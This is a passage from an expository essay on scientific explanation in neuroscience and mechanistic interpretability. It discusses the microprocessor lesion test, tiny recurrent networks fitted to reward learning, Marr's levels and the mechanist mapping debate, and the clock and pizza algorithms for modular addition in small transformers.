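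| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Some correct influences, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the method missed the influence of the accumulator on the registers |
| Reduce the activity in Space Invaders to six patterns | Some patterns followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The patterns do not explain how the chip processes instructions |

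The removal experiment is especially misleading. It can show that a game needs a particular transistor, but a transistor may be necessary for Donkey Kong only because that game, unlike the other two, uses part of an adder during start-up. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had made a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist, who tests computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes from those with video problems that the video card is necessary for video. As with lesions in the fish's brain, this conclusion does not explain what the necessary part does.

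Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too readily from processors to brains. A small team of engineers designs a processor, and its transistors are all of one type and behave predictably, whereas brains evolved and have varied, noisy cells that can take over from damaged areas. Most of these differences should make the processor easier to understand, which strengthens the test. But brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip, so a cell's preferences may be better evidence of its role.

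The choice of behaviours is a more serious weakness. Starting a video game requires many operations at once, which makes it a poor way to study a single operation such as addition. Jonas and Kording agreed that removing transistors could have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation. They chose games partly because biologists cannot usually make a brain perform one operation in isolation. Heiligenberg's group came closer than most to doing this by choosing a fish with a simple, reliable response to a signal they could control.

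The instructions for each game also come from a cartridge, and the same processor runs all three. Even a perfect account of the processor would not explain how Donkey Kong works without an account of the program. Brains do not separate program from hardware so neatly, but the same problem can arise when one brain area takes part in many tasks.

A researcher with the right hypothesis would do much better. A one-bit adder, which adds one column of digits in a binary cash register, has three inputs. It outputs a sum of 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and a carry of 1 if at least two are. Anyone who could find the adder and set its inputs would need only eight trials, one for each combination of inputs, to discover this rule. Jonas and Kording thought such a search might succeed for someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to a small part of the chip.

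Their test is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis about what the system computes than against the work on fish and flies, where researchers already knew from behaviour which steps to look for. But even with such guidance and access to every internal value of an artificial network, researchers may find that more than one algorithm fits.

### Fitting very small networks to choices

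Forming a good hypothesis is the critical first step of the method, and it has traditionally depended on the researcher's imagination. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) automated part of this step. They used eight datasets from animals and people learning which choices brought rewards. Two monkeys, for example, chose between an option that was rewarded 70% of the time and one that was rewarded 30% of the time. The probabilities swapped without warning partway through each block of 80 trials.

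Ji-An and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict each individual's choices. The network was recurrent, so the activations of its units after one trial influenced their activations on the next, and it could remember earlier outcomes. On each trial it received the previous choice and its result, and gave a probability for each possible next choice. Many of the networks had only one to four units, so the researchers could inspect how they worked.

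Even a network with one or two units had 40 to 80 adjustable weights, whereas the usual psychological models had between 2 and 10 parameters. A more flexible model can match its training data more closely just by fitting noise. To guard against this, Ji-An and colleagues divided each animal's trials into ten parts and scored each model only on parts it had not been trained on. In every animal dataset, the networks predicted choices better than any of the more than 30 established models and variants. Two units were enough for the monkeys, and four worked best for 17 mice in a more complicated task.

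The method needs a lot of data. Networks required 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the established models, but the human experiments had only 150 to 200 trials per person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all the participants, then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for one person. In a test on one mouse, this approach reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, part of what the small network learns comes from other individuals, so it is weaker evidence about any one of them. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, which makes them harder to interpret than smaller networks.

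For the simplest networks, the researchers expressed the current preference between options A and B as

L = log(P(A)/P(B))

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each one. L is positive if the individual prefers A, negative if it prefers B, and zero if it is indifferent. They plotted how much L changed after each kind of outcome, starting from different values of L, and compared the plots with those of familiar learning rules.

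A learner using one familiar rule, Bayesian inference, assumes that either A or B is the better option and works out which is more likely. With the monkeys' rewards, A fails 30% of the time if A is better and 70% of the time if B is better. One failure of A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by 3/7, and so does one success of B, so the learner treats the two outcomes as equivalent. The learner also allows for the possibility of a swap.

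A model-free learner instead keeps a value V for an option and moves it towards the latest reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate. In the one-variable version that Ji-An and colleagues compared with the network, failures move the learner towards indifference but do not make it favour the other option. The network fitted to one monkey also moved towards indifference after failures, and its preference changed sharply after unexpected rewards. Both features suggest that the monkey learned more like the model-free learner than the Bayesian one.

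The network also revealed patterns that none of the established models included. The monkey's learning rate varied with its current preference. A two-unit network suggested that when an option failed, its value drifted towards the other option's value rather than towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues tested this hypothesis separately by adding the drift to an ordinary model-free rule. The new rule predicted choices better than a rule with drift towards zero, and almost as well as the network.

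Ji-An and colleagues also tested their method on simulated learners that followed known model-free or Bayesian rules. The best networks predicted the choices as well as the rules that had generated them, and had the same number of variables. The method can therefore recover important features of a rule if it can represent that rule. The researchers acknowledge that the type of unit they used may limit the patterns that very small networks can produce, and that more complex behaviour may require other designs.

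Earlier researchers had trained an artificial neural network to earn rewards in a two-stage task and concluded from its choices that it planned with a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Ji-An and colleagues trained such a network, plotted how its preferences changed, and found that it behaved more like a Bayesian learner than a planner. The original measures, including how often the network repeated a choice after each kind of outcome, could not distinguish the two strategies.

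### Whether a better fit means a better explanation

Anderson's theorem still applies to these networks. Suppose one model stores the values of two options, V_A and V_B, and another stores their sum, s = V_A + V_B, and their difference, d = V_A − V_B. Since V_A = (s + d)/2 and V_B = (s − d)/2, the second model holds the same information as the first. If A succeeds, the first model raises V_A by α(1 − V_A) and leaves V_B alone, while the second raises both s and d by that amount. The models predict the same choices on every trial, so their fit to the choices cannot distinguish them.

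A neuroscientist testing the first model would nevertheless look for some neurons that follow the value of A and others that follow the value of B. Under the second model, they would look for some that follow how rewarding the options are overall and others that follow which option is better. The models share the number of variables and the way preferences change, which are the features Ji-An and colleagues emphasised. Their conclusions about L are safer than any claim about what a particular unit represents, because L comes directly from the predicted choices.

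Other researchers search for computer programs instead of training networks. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes this approach and cites *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro and colleagues, 2025) as an example. Researchers ask a large language model to write short programs, each a possible rule for making choices, and fit them to human or animal data. A person can read the best-fitting program without working out what a network's weights mean.

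A readable program can still contain parts that the data do not determine. Suppose a program multiplies the difference between two values by a sensitivity to reward ρ, and then by a consistency of choice β:

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−βρ(V_A − V_B)))

Setting ρ to 2 and β to 3 gives exactly the same choices as setting ρ to 1 and β to 6. A psychologist might describe a person with the first settings as more sensitive to reward and a person with the second as more consistent, but the data determine only the product, 6. Fitting more trials would not separate the two parameters. The researcher should either use a single parameter in the program or find an experiment that affects ρ and β differently.

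Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, argue that automated searches for cognitive models often favour accurate predictions over plausible structure and identifiable parameters. Their system, DisCo, repeatedly varies and selects programs, rejects those with an invalid structure, and removes redundant parameters. On three behavioural tasks, its models predicted about as well as models specialists had built for each task. Without a structural check, the search tended to produce models that violated known constraints on behaviour and related less consistently to other measures of people's cognition. Those measures are valuable because the search did not use them to choose the program.

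Better prediction is therefore most informative when it reveals something missing from an existing model, as it did with the drift in the monkeys' values. When two models predict almost equally well, a small advantage is less informative because it may reflect one model's flexibility or the choice of task. The next step is then to find an input for which the models make different predictions, or a measurement inside the brain that would distinguish their variables.

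Disagreements over which algorithm is used may sometimes be partly about names. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* trained recurrent networks, with different limits on processing and memory, on a task that people had also performed. Networks without limits found an optimal strategy that differed substantially from people's. A processing bottleneck pushed networks towards a hierarchical strategy, while limits on working memory changed how much they relied on counterfactuals (what would have happened under a different choice). The network that most closely matched people had all the limits inferred from human behaviour. Varying the limits suggested that the strategies were regions of a continuum. Someone near the border between two regions might not be using either algorithm in its textbook form, and an experiment designed to choose between them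 would then clearly favour one even though neither exactly described what the person was doing.

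## Does an algorithm explain, or only a mechanism?

Some philosophers think that the correct algorithm for a behaviour already explains it. Others think that the algorithm only describes the behaviour until someone shows which parts of the brain carry out its steps.

### Marr's argument and the autonomy of levels

Marr held that nobody can understand the parts of a system without knowing which problem the system solves. His argument assumes that the important features of a part depend on its job, and that its job depends on the problem, which involves facts outside the system. The brainstem cells that hold the eyes in position illustrate both assumptions. Some of them keep firing after a brief velocity signal has ended. This would be a fault if their job were to report velocity, but it makes sense once we know that they must integrate velocity to hold the eyes in position. Marr's argument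 does not imply that knowing the problem is enough to understand the parts.

Some philosophers and psychologists went further and claimed that psychology is autonomous, meaning that it can explain the mind by its computations without help from neuroscience. Their usual reason was multiple realisation. If brains, transistors and wooden toys can all run the same algorithm, then the algorithm does not depend on facts about any of them. But this argument only concerns what an algorithm is, and looking inside a particular system can still help show which algorithm it uses. For example, opening a cash register can help show whether it adds by carrying digits or by counting.

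It is easier to defend a weaker kind of autonomy, in which an explanation describes a computation without tying it to one set of parts but is still constrained by the limits of neurons, such as their speed. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that we can explain an ability by identifying the mathematical function a system computes and showing how computing it, in the system's normal environment, amounts to having that ability. For the eye-movement cells, the function is integration. On Egan's view, such an account can be an explanation even if nobody knows how the neurons integrate.

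### The mapping requirement

In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver begins by distinguishing between modelling what something does and explaining it. Ptolemy's models trace the paths of the planets through the night sky but do not explain them. A Tinkertoy machine can match people at tic-tac-toe, but nobody believes its blueprint explains how people play.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this difference into a requirement, known as model-to-mechanism mapping. A model in systems or cognitive neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if

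1. its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and
2. the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts.

The argument that only a mechanism explains starts from the premise that a model can predict something without explaining it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Gervais says the trouble with equating prediction and explanation is well documented. The second premise is that an explanation must also give information about causes, and the third is that the causes of behaviour in a brain are organised parts and their activities. It follows that a model explains only as far as it gives information about those parts. Most of the dispute is about the second and third premises.

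One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of two-handed movement. People who wag their index fingers in alternation, and gradually speed up, suddenly switch to moving them symmetrically. Let φ be the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 for symmetrical movement and π for alternation. The model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Near alternation, a small deviation x changes at a rate of about (a − 4b)x, so it shrinks if 4b is larger than a and grows if 4b is smaller. The model reproduces the switch if b/a falls as the fingers speed up, because alternation becomes unstable once the ratio drops below 1/4. But a and b do not stand for any particular muscle, nerve or brain region, so by the mapping requirement the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

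The requirement is less strict than it first appears. In *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, Kaplan (2011) treats explanatory force as a matter of degree. In a passage that Ross quotes, Kaplan and Craver allow a model to reveal a mechanism "however dimly". Craver also rates models on two separate scales, so a model can be correct but incomplete, or detailed but wrong. One scale runs from how a mechanism could possibly work to how it actually works, and the other from a sketch with gaps to a complete description.

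Mechanists reply to philosophers like Egan that a description of what a system computes explains something because it is a sketch, the beginning of a mechanistic explanation with the parts still to be filled in. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, rejects this, arguing that some psychological models of object recognition and categorisation are not mechanistic but still meet the normal standards for explanations. Both sides accept that an explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different, but they disagree about which models can do that.

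### Explaining why a brain computes something

In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that the mapping requirement overlooks models that explain why a circuit computes what it does. One of her main examples is normalisation, which David Heeger proposed in 1992 for cells in the visual cortex. A cell that prefers vertical bars responds less when a horizontal bar crosses the vertical one, even though its input from earlier visual stages should be the same. In Heeger's model, a cell's response is its own drive divided by the total drive of the local population plus a constant:

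response of cell i = Eᵢ / (σ² + sum of all E)

Suppose σ² is 10, and a vertical bar gives one cell a drive of 30 and its neighbours none. The cell's response is 30/40, or 0.75. If a horizontal bar then gives a neighbour a drive of 30, the first cell's response falls to 30/70, or 0.43.

This accounts for the suppression but not for why the brain would divide in this way. An efficient-coding explanation addresses that by showing how a computation helps neurons transmit information with limited resources. Suppose two cells have drives of 30 and 10 in a low-contrast scene, and 300 and 100 in the same scene at high contrast. Without normalisation, each cell would need a tenfold range of firing rates. With normalisation, their responses rise only from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.73 and 0.24. The first cell still responds three times as strongly as the second, and most of their range remains free to signal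 what is in the scene.

In a 2010 simulation of part of the fruit fly's sense of smell, normalisation made the neurons' responses less correlated, and so less redundant. The simulation represented each neuron by a single number and included only 24 of the roughly 50 cell types in that area. It was far too abstract to show how the cells carry out the division, but it could still show what purpose the division serves.

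Chirimuuta's argument also relies on the computation being widespread. Louie and Glimcher (2019) point out that different biophysical and network mechanisms carry out such computations, so only the form of the computation stays the same. Describing any one mechanism could not explain why the others compute the same thing, but the benefit of the computation might. In *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018), Chirimuuta also argues that some efficient-coding explanations closely resemble non-causal explanations in physics and biology.

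Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, makes a related objection using minimal models, which deliberately leave out details to show why those details make no difference. Physicists use them to explain why materials with different microscopic structures go through similar phase transitions. Ross argues that a mathematical model from neuroscience explains in the same way and does not fit the mechanists' framework.

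In *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, Wajnerman Paz (2017) replies that researchers mostly interpret models like normalisation mechanistically. In another 2017 paper, Wajnerman Paz accepts that such models imply some pluralism about explanation, but considers this compatible with certain general claims about mechanisms. This compromise is reasonable, because how a cell's response falls and why a brain would have such cells are different questions. But it requires mechanists to give up the claim that every explanation in neuroscience works by revealing a mechanism.

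Arguments from efficiency can also mislead. They would favour timing signals against the pacemaker, but neither *Eigenmannia* nor *Gymnarchus* does this. *Eigenmannia* probably doesn't because its brain lacks the necessary axons, which is a fact about the mechanism.

### Studying behaviour first

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) are concerned with the order of research. They criticise the belief that researchers can explain behaviour mainly by manipulating neurons to see which are necessary or sufficient for it. They use the analogy of software and hardware to ask whether examining the processors is the best way to discover the processes that run on them.

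Krakauer and colleagues argue that nobody knows in advance which level of brain organisation is relevant to a given behaviour. They also argue that circuits do not match behaviours one to one, since different circuits can produce the same behaviour and one circuit can produce several. They conclude that manipulating circuits is not enough, and that breaking behaviour into its parts through theory and experiment is an equally important form of understanding. They think this should come first in most cases.

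The electric fish support this. *Sternopygus* has neurons that distinguish positive from negative Df but does not avoid jamming, so someone who knew only about the neurons could easily have concluded that it does. The microprocessor experiment also showed that one learns little by removing parts without knowing what the system is doing.

The choice of behaviour matters too. In an interview with Jim Rutt, Krakauer defined behaviour, for this purpose, as ecologically valid actions that an animal takes to pursue its goals successfully. A tethered fly turning with moving stripes only partly fits this definition, although researchers have learned a great deal about motion vision from it.

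But if different circuits can produce the same behaviour, the behaviour alone cannot identify the circuit, and often cannot identify the algorithm. Bechtel and Shagrir take a middle position, in which each of Marr's levels contributes something the others do not and findings at one level constrain the others. In research on the fly's T4 cells, the algorithm and the circuit each informed the other. The correlation detector helped correct the mistaken idea that Tm3 and Mi1 were its two arms, and the study of Mi9 later led to an explanation of multiplication that the algorithm had given no reason to expect.

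### The fish's rule and the beetle's detector

Before anyone had matched the steps of the jamming avoidance response to neurons, researchers could say why a fish at 500 Hz lowers its frequency when it meets a neighbour at 504 Hz. They could also predict what would happen if an experimenter removed the timing differences between areas of the fish's skin. Marr and Egan would count this as an explanation.

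The rule only partly met the mapping requirement. Areas of skin are identifiable parts of the fish, and experiments on curarised fish had shown that timing differences between them affect the fish's response, so those steps of the rule referred to real causes. The step that combines timing with amplitude did not yet correspond to any known part or activity. In Craver's terms, the rule was a sketch, largely correct but with gaps. It was still much better than a description, because it correctly predicted the effects of interventions that no fish would meet in nature.

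The rule did not explain why the response fades at large frequency differences, or why the fish raises and lowers its frequency through separate pathways. To answer those questions, researchers had to study synapses and brain nuclei. But the rule had already explained the direction of the shift, rather than merely describing it, before they discovered the neurons.

The correlation detector that Hassenstein and Reichardt inferred from the beetle is a harder case, because part of it turned out not to describe the fly. In 1956 it was a proposal about how an insect could detect motion. Researchers later confirmed the delayed comparison and the subtraction in the fly, but not the multiplication of signed signals. By the mapping requirement, the detector was already a partial explanation of the fly's motion vision in 1956, but for about half a century nobody could tell which parts were explanatory.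 The requirement can still be right about what explanation is, since an explanation can be correct before anyone confirms it, but it gave researchers in the 1950s little help in deciding how far to trust the model.

The detector's best-known success is explaining how an insect's turning depends on the width and speed of moving stripes. The Barlow-Levick detector explains this equally well, so the success did not depend on the part that proved wrong. Ross's point about minimal models applies here, because an explanation of the turning can leave out the difference between the two detectors, although that difference is essential to explaining how a T4 cell responds to two flashes.

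### Systems without a clean algorithm

Marr's scheme assumes that there is an algorithm to find, but some systems may not follow a definite series of steps. For example, the two terms in the equation for the fish's response near zero Df, return and escape, act continuously, so neither comes first. The terms in the model of finger movements also act continuously.

Many philosophers have assumed that dynamical models explain behaviour by deriving it from general laws. In *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Zednik (2011) argues that some of these models instead describe mechanisms, with equations that specify how the parts affect one another. If so, an equation can serve as an algorithmic description by stating which quantities a system tracks and how each one changes. Marr's algorithmic level would still apply, but it would have to include continuous processes as well as step-by-step procedures.

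Trained neural networks raise a different problem, because their procedures may be too irregular to summarise. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) propose that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve. They propose that, at the algorithmic level, networks approximate these systems through processes that are not symbolic. This would explain behaviour that strict rules do not predict, such as when people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere with judging whether an argument is logically valid.

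This reply keeps the three levels but drops the expectation that the algorithm will be short. If the only accurate account of the steps were a list of everything the network does, the algorithmic level would add nothing to the implementational one. Griffiths and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the view that networks simply implement symbolic systems and the view that they are so different from such systems that symbols have no place in the explanation.

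An algorithm may also be a simplification that researchers impose on a messier system. Chirimuuta's later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, warns against taking simplified models of the brain literally. Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, questions whether simplifying a model prevents it from explaining. The cash register supports Figdor's doubt. The voltages in its transistors vary continuously, and engineers treat one range as 0 and another as 1. Describing the machine as adding binary digits ignores this variation, but the description works as long as the voltages stay within their ranges, which engineers can check with a voltmeter.

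### Disagreement about where the levels divide

Another objection is that the number of levels is arbitrary. Marr and Poggio originally proposed four, and researchers who agree on three still draw the boundaries differently. Ku and colleagues place a language model's circuits and individual units at the implementational level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies that level with the multiplication of activations by weights and the hardware that performs it. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer in that paper to the computations a network carries out, they mean the two higher levels.

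The two groups can agree on all the facts. Whether a circuit counts as implementation or algorithm depends on which system one is explaining and how one describes the circuit, as with the one-bit adder in a cash register. Listing the units that are active during addition identifies parts, but to give an algorithm, a researcher also has to say what the units' values represent and how the network combines them.

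### A complete explanation that explains very little

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every output of an artificial neural network already has one trivial explanation, the trace, which records the whole calculation for a particular input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the input gives that output.

Consider a network that receives two positive numbers x and y, and has two hidden units. Let f turn negative numbers into zero and leave the rest unchanged:

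h₁ = f(x − y)

h₂ = f(y)

output = h₁ + h₂

For the inputs 7 and 4, the trace is h₁ = 3, h₂ = 4, output = 7. The trace is complete, but it does not show which function the network computes, since a network that always copied its first input would also output 7. This network returns the larger of its two inputs. The first unit holds the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it does not, and adding this to y gives the larger number. This explanation covers every pair of positive inputs.

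The trace fully meets the mapping requirement, since every value belongs to an identifiable unit and every step is a causal relation between units. Kaplan wrote that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. By that standard, no model could explain better than a trace. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan denied that mechanists have to welcome every added detail. Mechanists can say that only relevant details count, but they can't decide which details are relevant until they have said what needs explaining. A trace explains one output, whereas researchers usually want to know why the network produces the outputs it does across a range of inputs.

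A trace for every input wouldn't help much either. Anyone with the weights can rerun the network to find out what would happen if an input or an activation were different, but they have to work out each answer separately. A network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for a single input, which would fill 20 million pages if printed at fifty to a page.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Someone who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length with only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Compression alone is not sufficient, because a compressed file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, include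 the missing condition in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires researchers to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

How much detail an explanation should keep depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a network, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a much more precise one. They also require an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs, so a rule for carrying cannot explain a network that counts.

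## Recovering an algorithm from a small trained network

Most studies of how trained networks add have used addition modulo a prime number, which works like addition on a clock face. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, where p is the modulus, and then start again from 0. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Researchers know which function such a network should compute, and they can check its output for every possible input. They have analysed these networks more fully than any others, but still disagree about which algorithm the networks use.

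### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to add modulo 113. The network turns each input number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. An attention step combines the embeddings, using weights that depend on the inputs, and a layer of 512 units processes the result. The network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

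Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

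The network's behaviour gives few clues to what it learned. It performs the same number of operations for every pair of inputs, so timing is uninformative, and after training it makes almost no mistakes to analyse. Nanda and colleagues therefore had to start by examining the network's internals.

### Adding by rotation

They found that the network treats numbers as angles. Its embedding turns a number a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and each increase of 1 in a moves the point k/p of a turn. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles:

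cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give

cosine of the sum = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sine of the sum = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the coordinates of 2, which is at 102.9°. To turn them into an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. This takes another identity of the same kind, but the sine and cosine of c never change, so the network can store them in its output weights. It then adds up the scores for all its frequencies. Modulo 7 there are only three different frequencies:

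| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than 1 and 3. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015, which small errors elsewhere in the network could easily erase. Wrong candidates that score well at one frequency tend to score badly at another, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the correct answer's lead.

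### The evidence inside the network

The embedding had significant components at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Waves at these five frequencies reproduced the output weights with an error of less than 0.55%. This regularity is unlikely to arise by chance, but it does not show that the network adds angles.

The activations provide better evidence that the network adds angles. The output weights use ten combinations of the 512 units, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. If the network adds angles, these combinations should follow the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The predicted waves explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each combination. A weighted sum of the cosine scores at the five frequencies also explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits, 113 for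 each pair of inputs.

Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any of the five clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing all the other frequencies together lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten combinations from the activations, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

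These removals resemble lesions in a fish's brain, but researchers can also replace part of a network with what their explanation predicts. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 units with formulas that each used a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Researchers have since developed more formal tests of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

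Knowing the final algorithm also helped explain the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. Its reliance on them began to grow at about pass 1,400, but its performance on new pairs barely changed until about pass 9,400. The new algorithm developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. The improvement came when weight decay, a part of training that shrinks the weights, removed what the network had memorised. Their networks did not show this delayed improvement without weight decay or a similar constraint.

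*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further, suggesting that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Its networks had no attention, and their weights formed nearly square waves instead of smooth ones. The researchers trained some networks on many wrong labels, which left them with an accuracy of 0.40%. They then extracted the positions of the waves from these networks and used them to build idealised versions that scored 95.8%. The positions clearly contained useful information, but the researchers supplied the rest of the idealised networks, so the high score does not show that the original networks were already using the algorithm.

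### The pizza

Similar networks do not always seem to add angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always weighted both inputs equally. Adding angles requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. Ordinary attention can help with this because its weights depend on the inputs, whereas fixed attention can only add.

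Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which they called the clock. The network with fixed attention used one they called the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

For 5 and 4 modulo 7, with k = 1, the midpoint is at 231.4°, 0.90 from the centre. Doubling its angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 51.4°, which also doubles to 102.9°. All pairs with the same total modulo 7 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the regions around these lines are shaped like pizza slices. The network can therefore find the total by finding the line nearest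 the midpoint.

A network can approximately double an angle by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its units can easily compute absolute values, because if f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, then |x| = f(x) + f(−x).

The procedure works badly when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The score for candidate c therefore has an extra factor:

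clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, the correct answer gets these scores:

| Pair | Clock, any frequency | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 | Pizza, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

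The correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with "distance irrelevance", which is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference and 1 if the difference has no effect. It was 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention.

Another test measured how the logits responded to small changes in each embedding. The pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings at the start, so changing either has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the other network.

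Both networks added correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to damage them to produce informative errors. When they kept only one circle of the embedding at a time, the pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and with three circles the network answered every pair correctly.

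Zhong and colleagues next varied the attention gradually between fixed and ordinary. Networks mostly learned the clock algorithm when attention was strong and the pizza algorithm when it was weak, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to use a mixture of the two.

Many networks appeared to use neither procedure. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

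### Whether the clock and the pizza really differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer use the same procedure. They examined the signal that enters each unit before the unit applies f. In networks of both kinds it was approximately

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + φ)

where the shift φ differs between units but is the same for both inputs. A signal of this form depends on a and b only through their midpoint, as in a pizza. If attention had already added the angles, the signal would depend on a + b alone.

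Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this pattern in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, the signals entering the units at a given frequency formed the same disc of midpoints, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the signals' variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts were very similar whether attention was ordinary or fixed, although the small differences were statistically significant. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

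If attention does not multiply the inputs, the units must do so. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how units can do this in a network with no attention. They trained a single layer of 512 units to add modulo 23, and each unit learned a single frequency. After training, they replaced the activation function f with other functions. Squaring or taking the absolute value left accuracy at 100%, but cubing or passing the signal on unchanged reduced it to about 4%, no better than chance.

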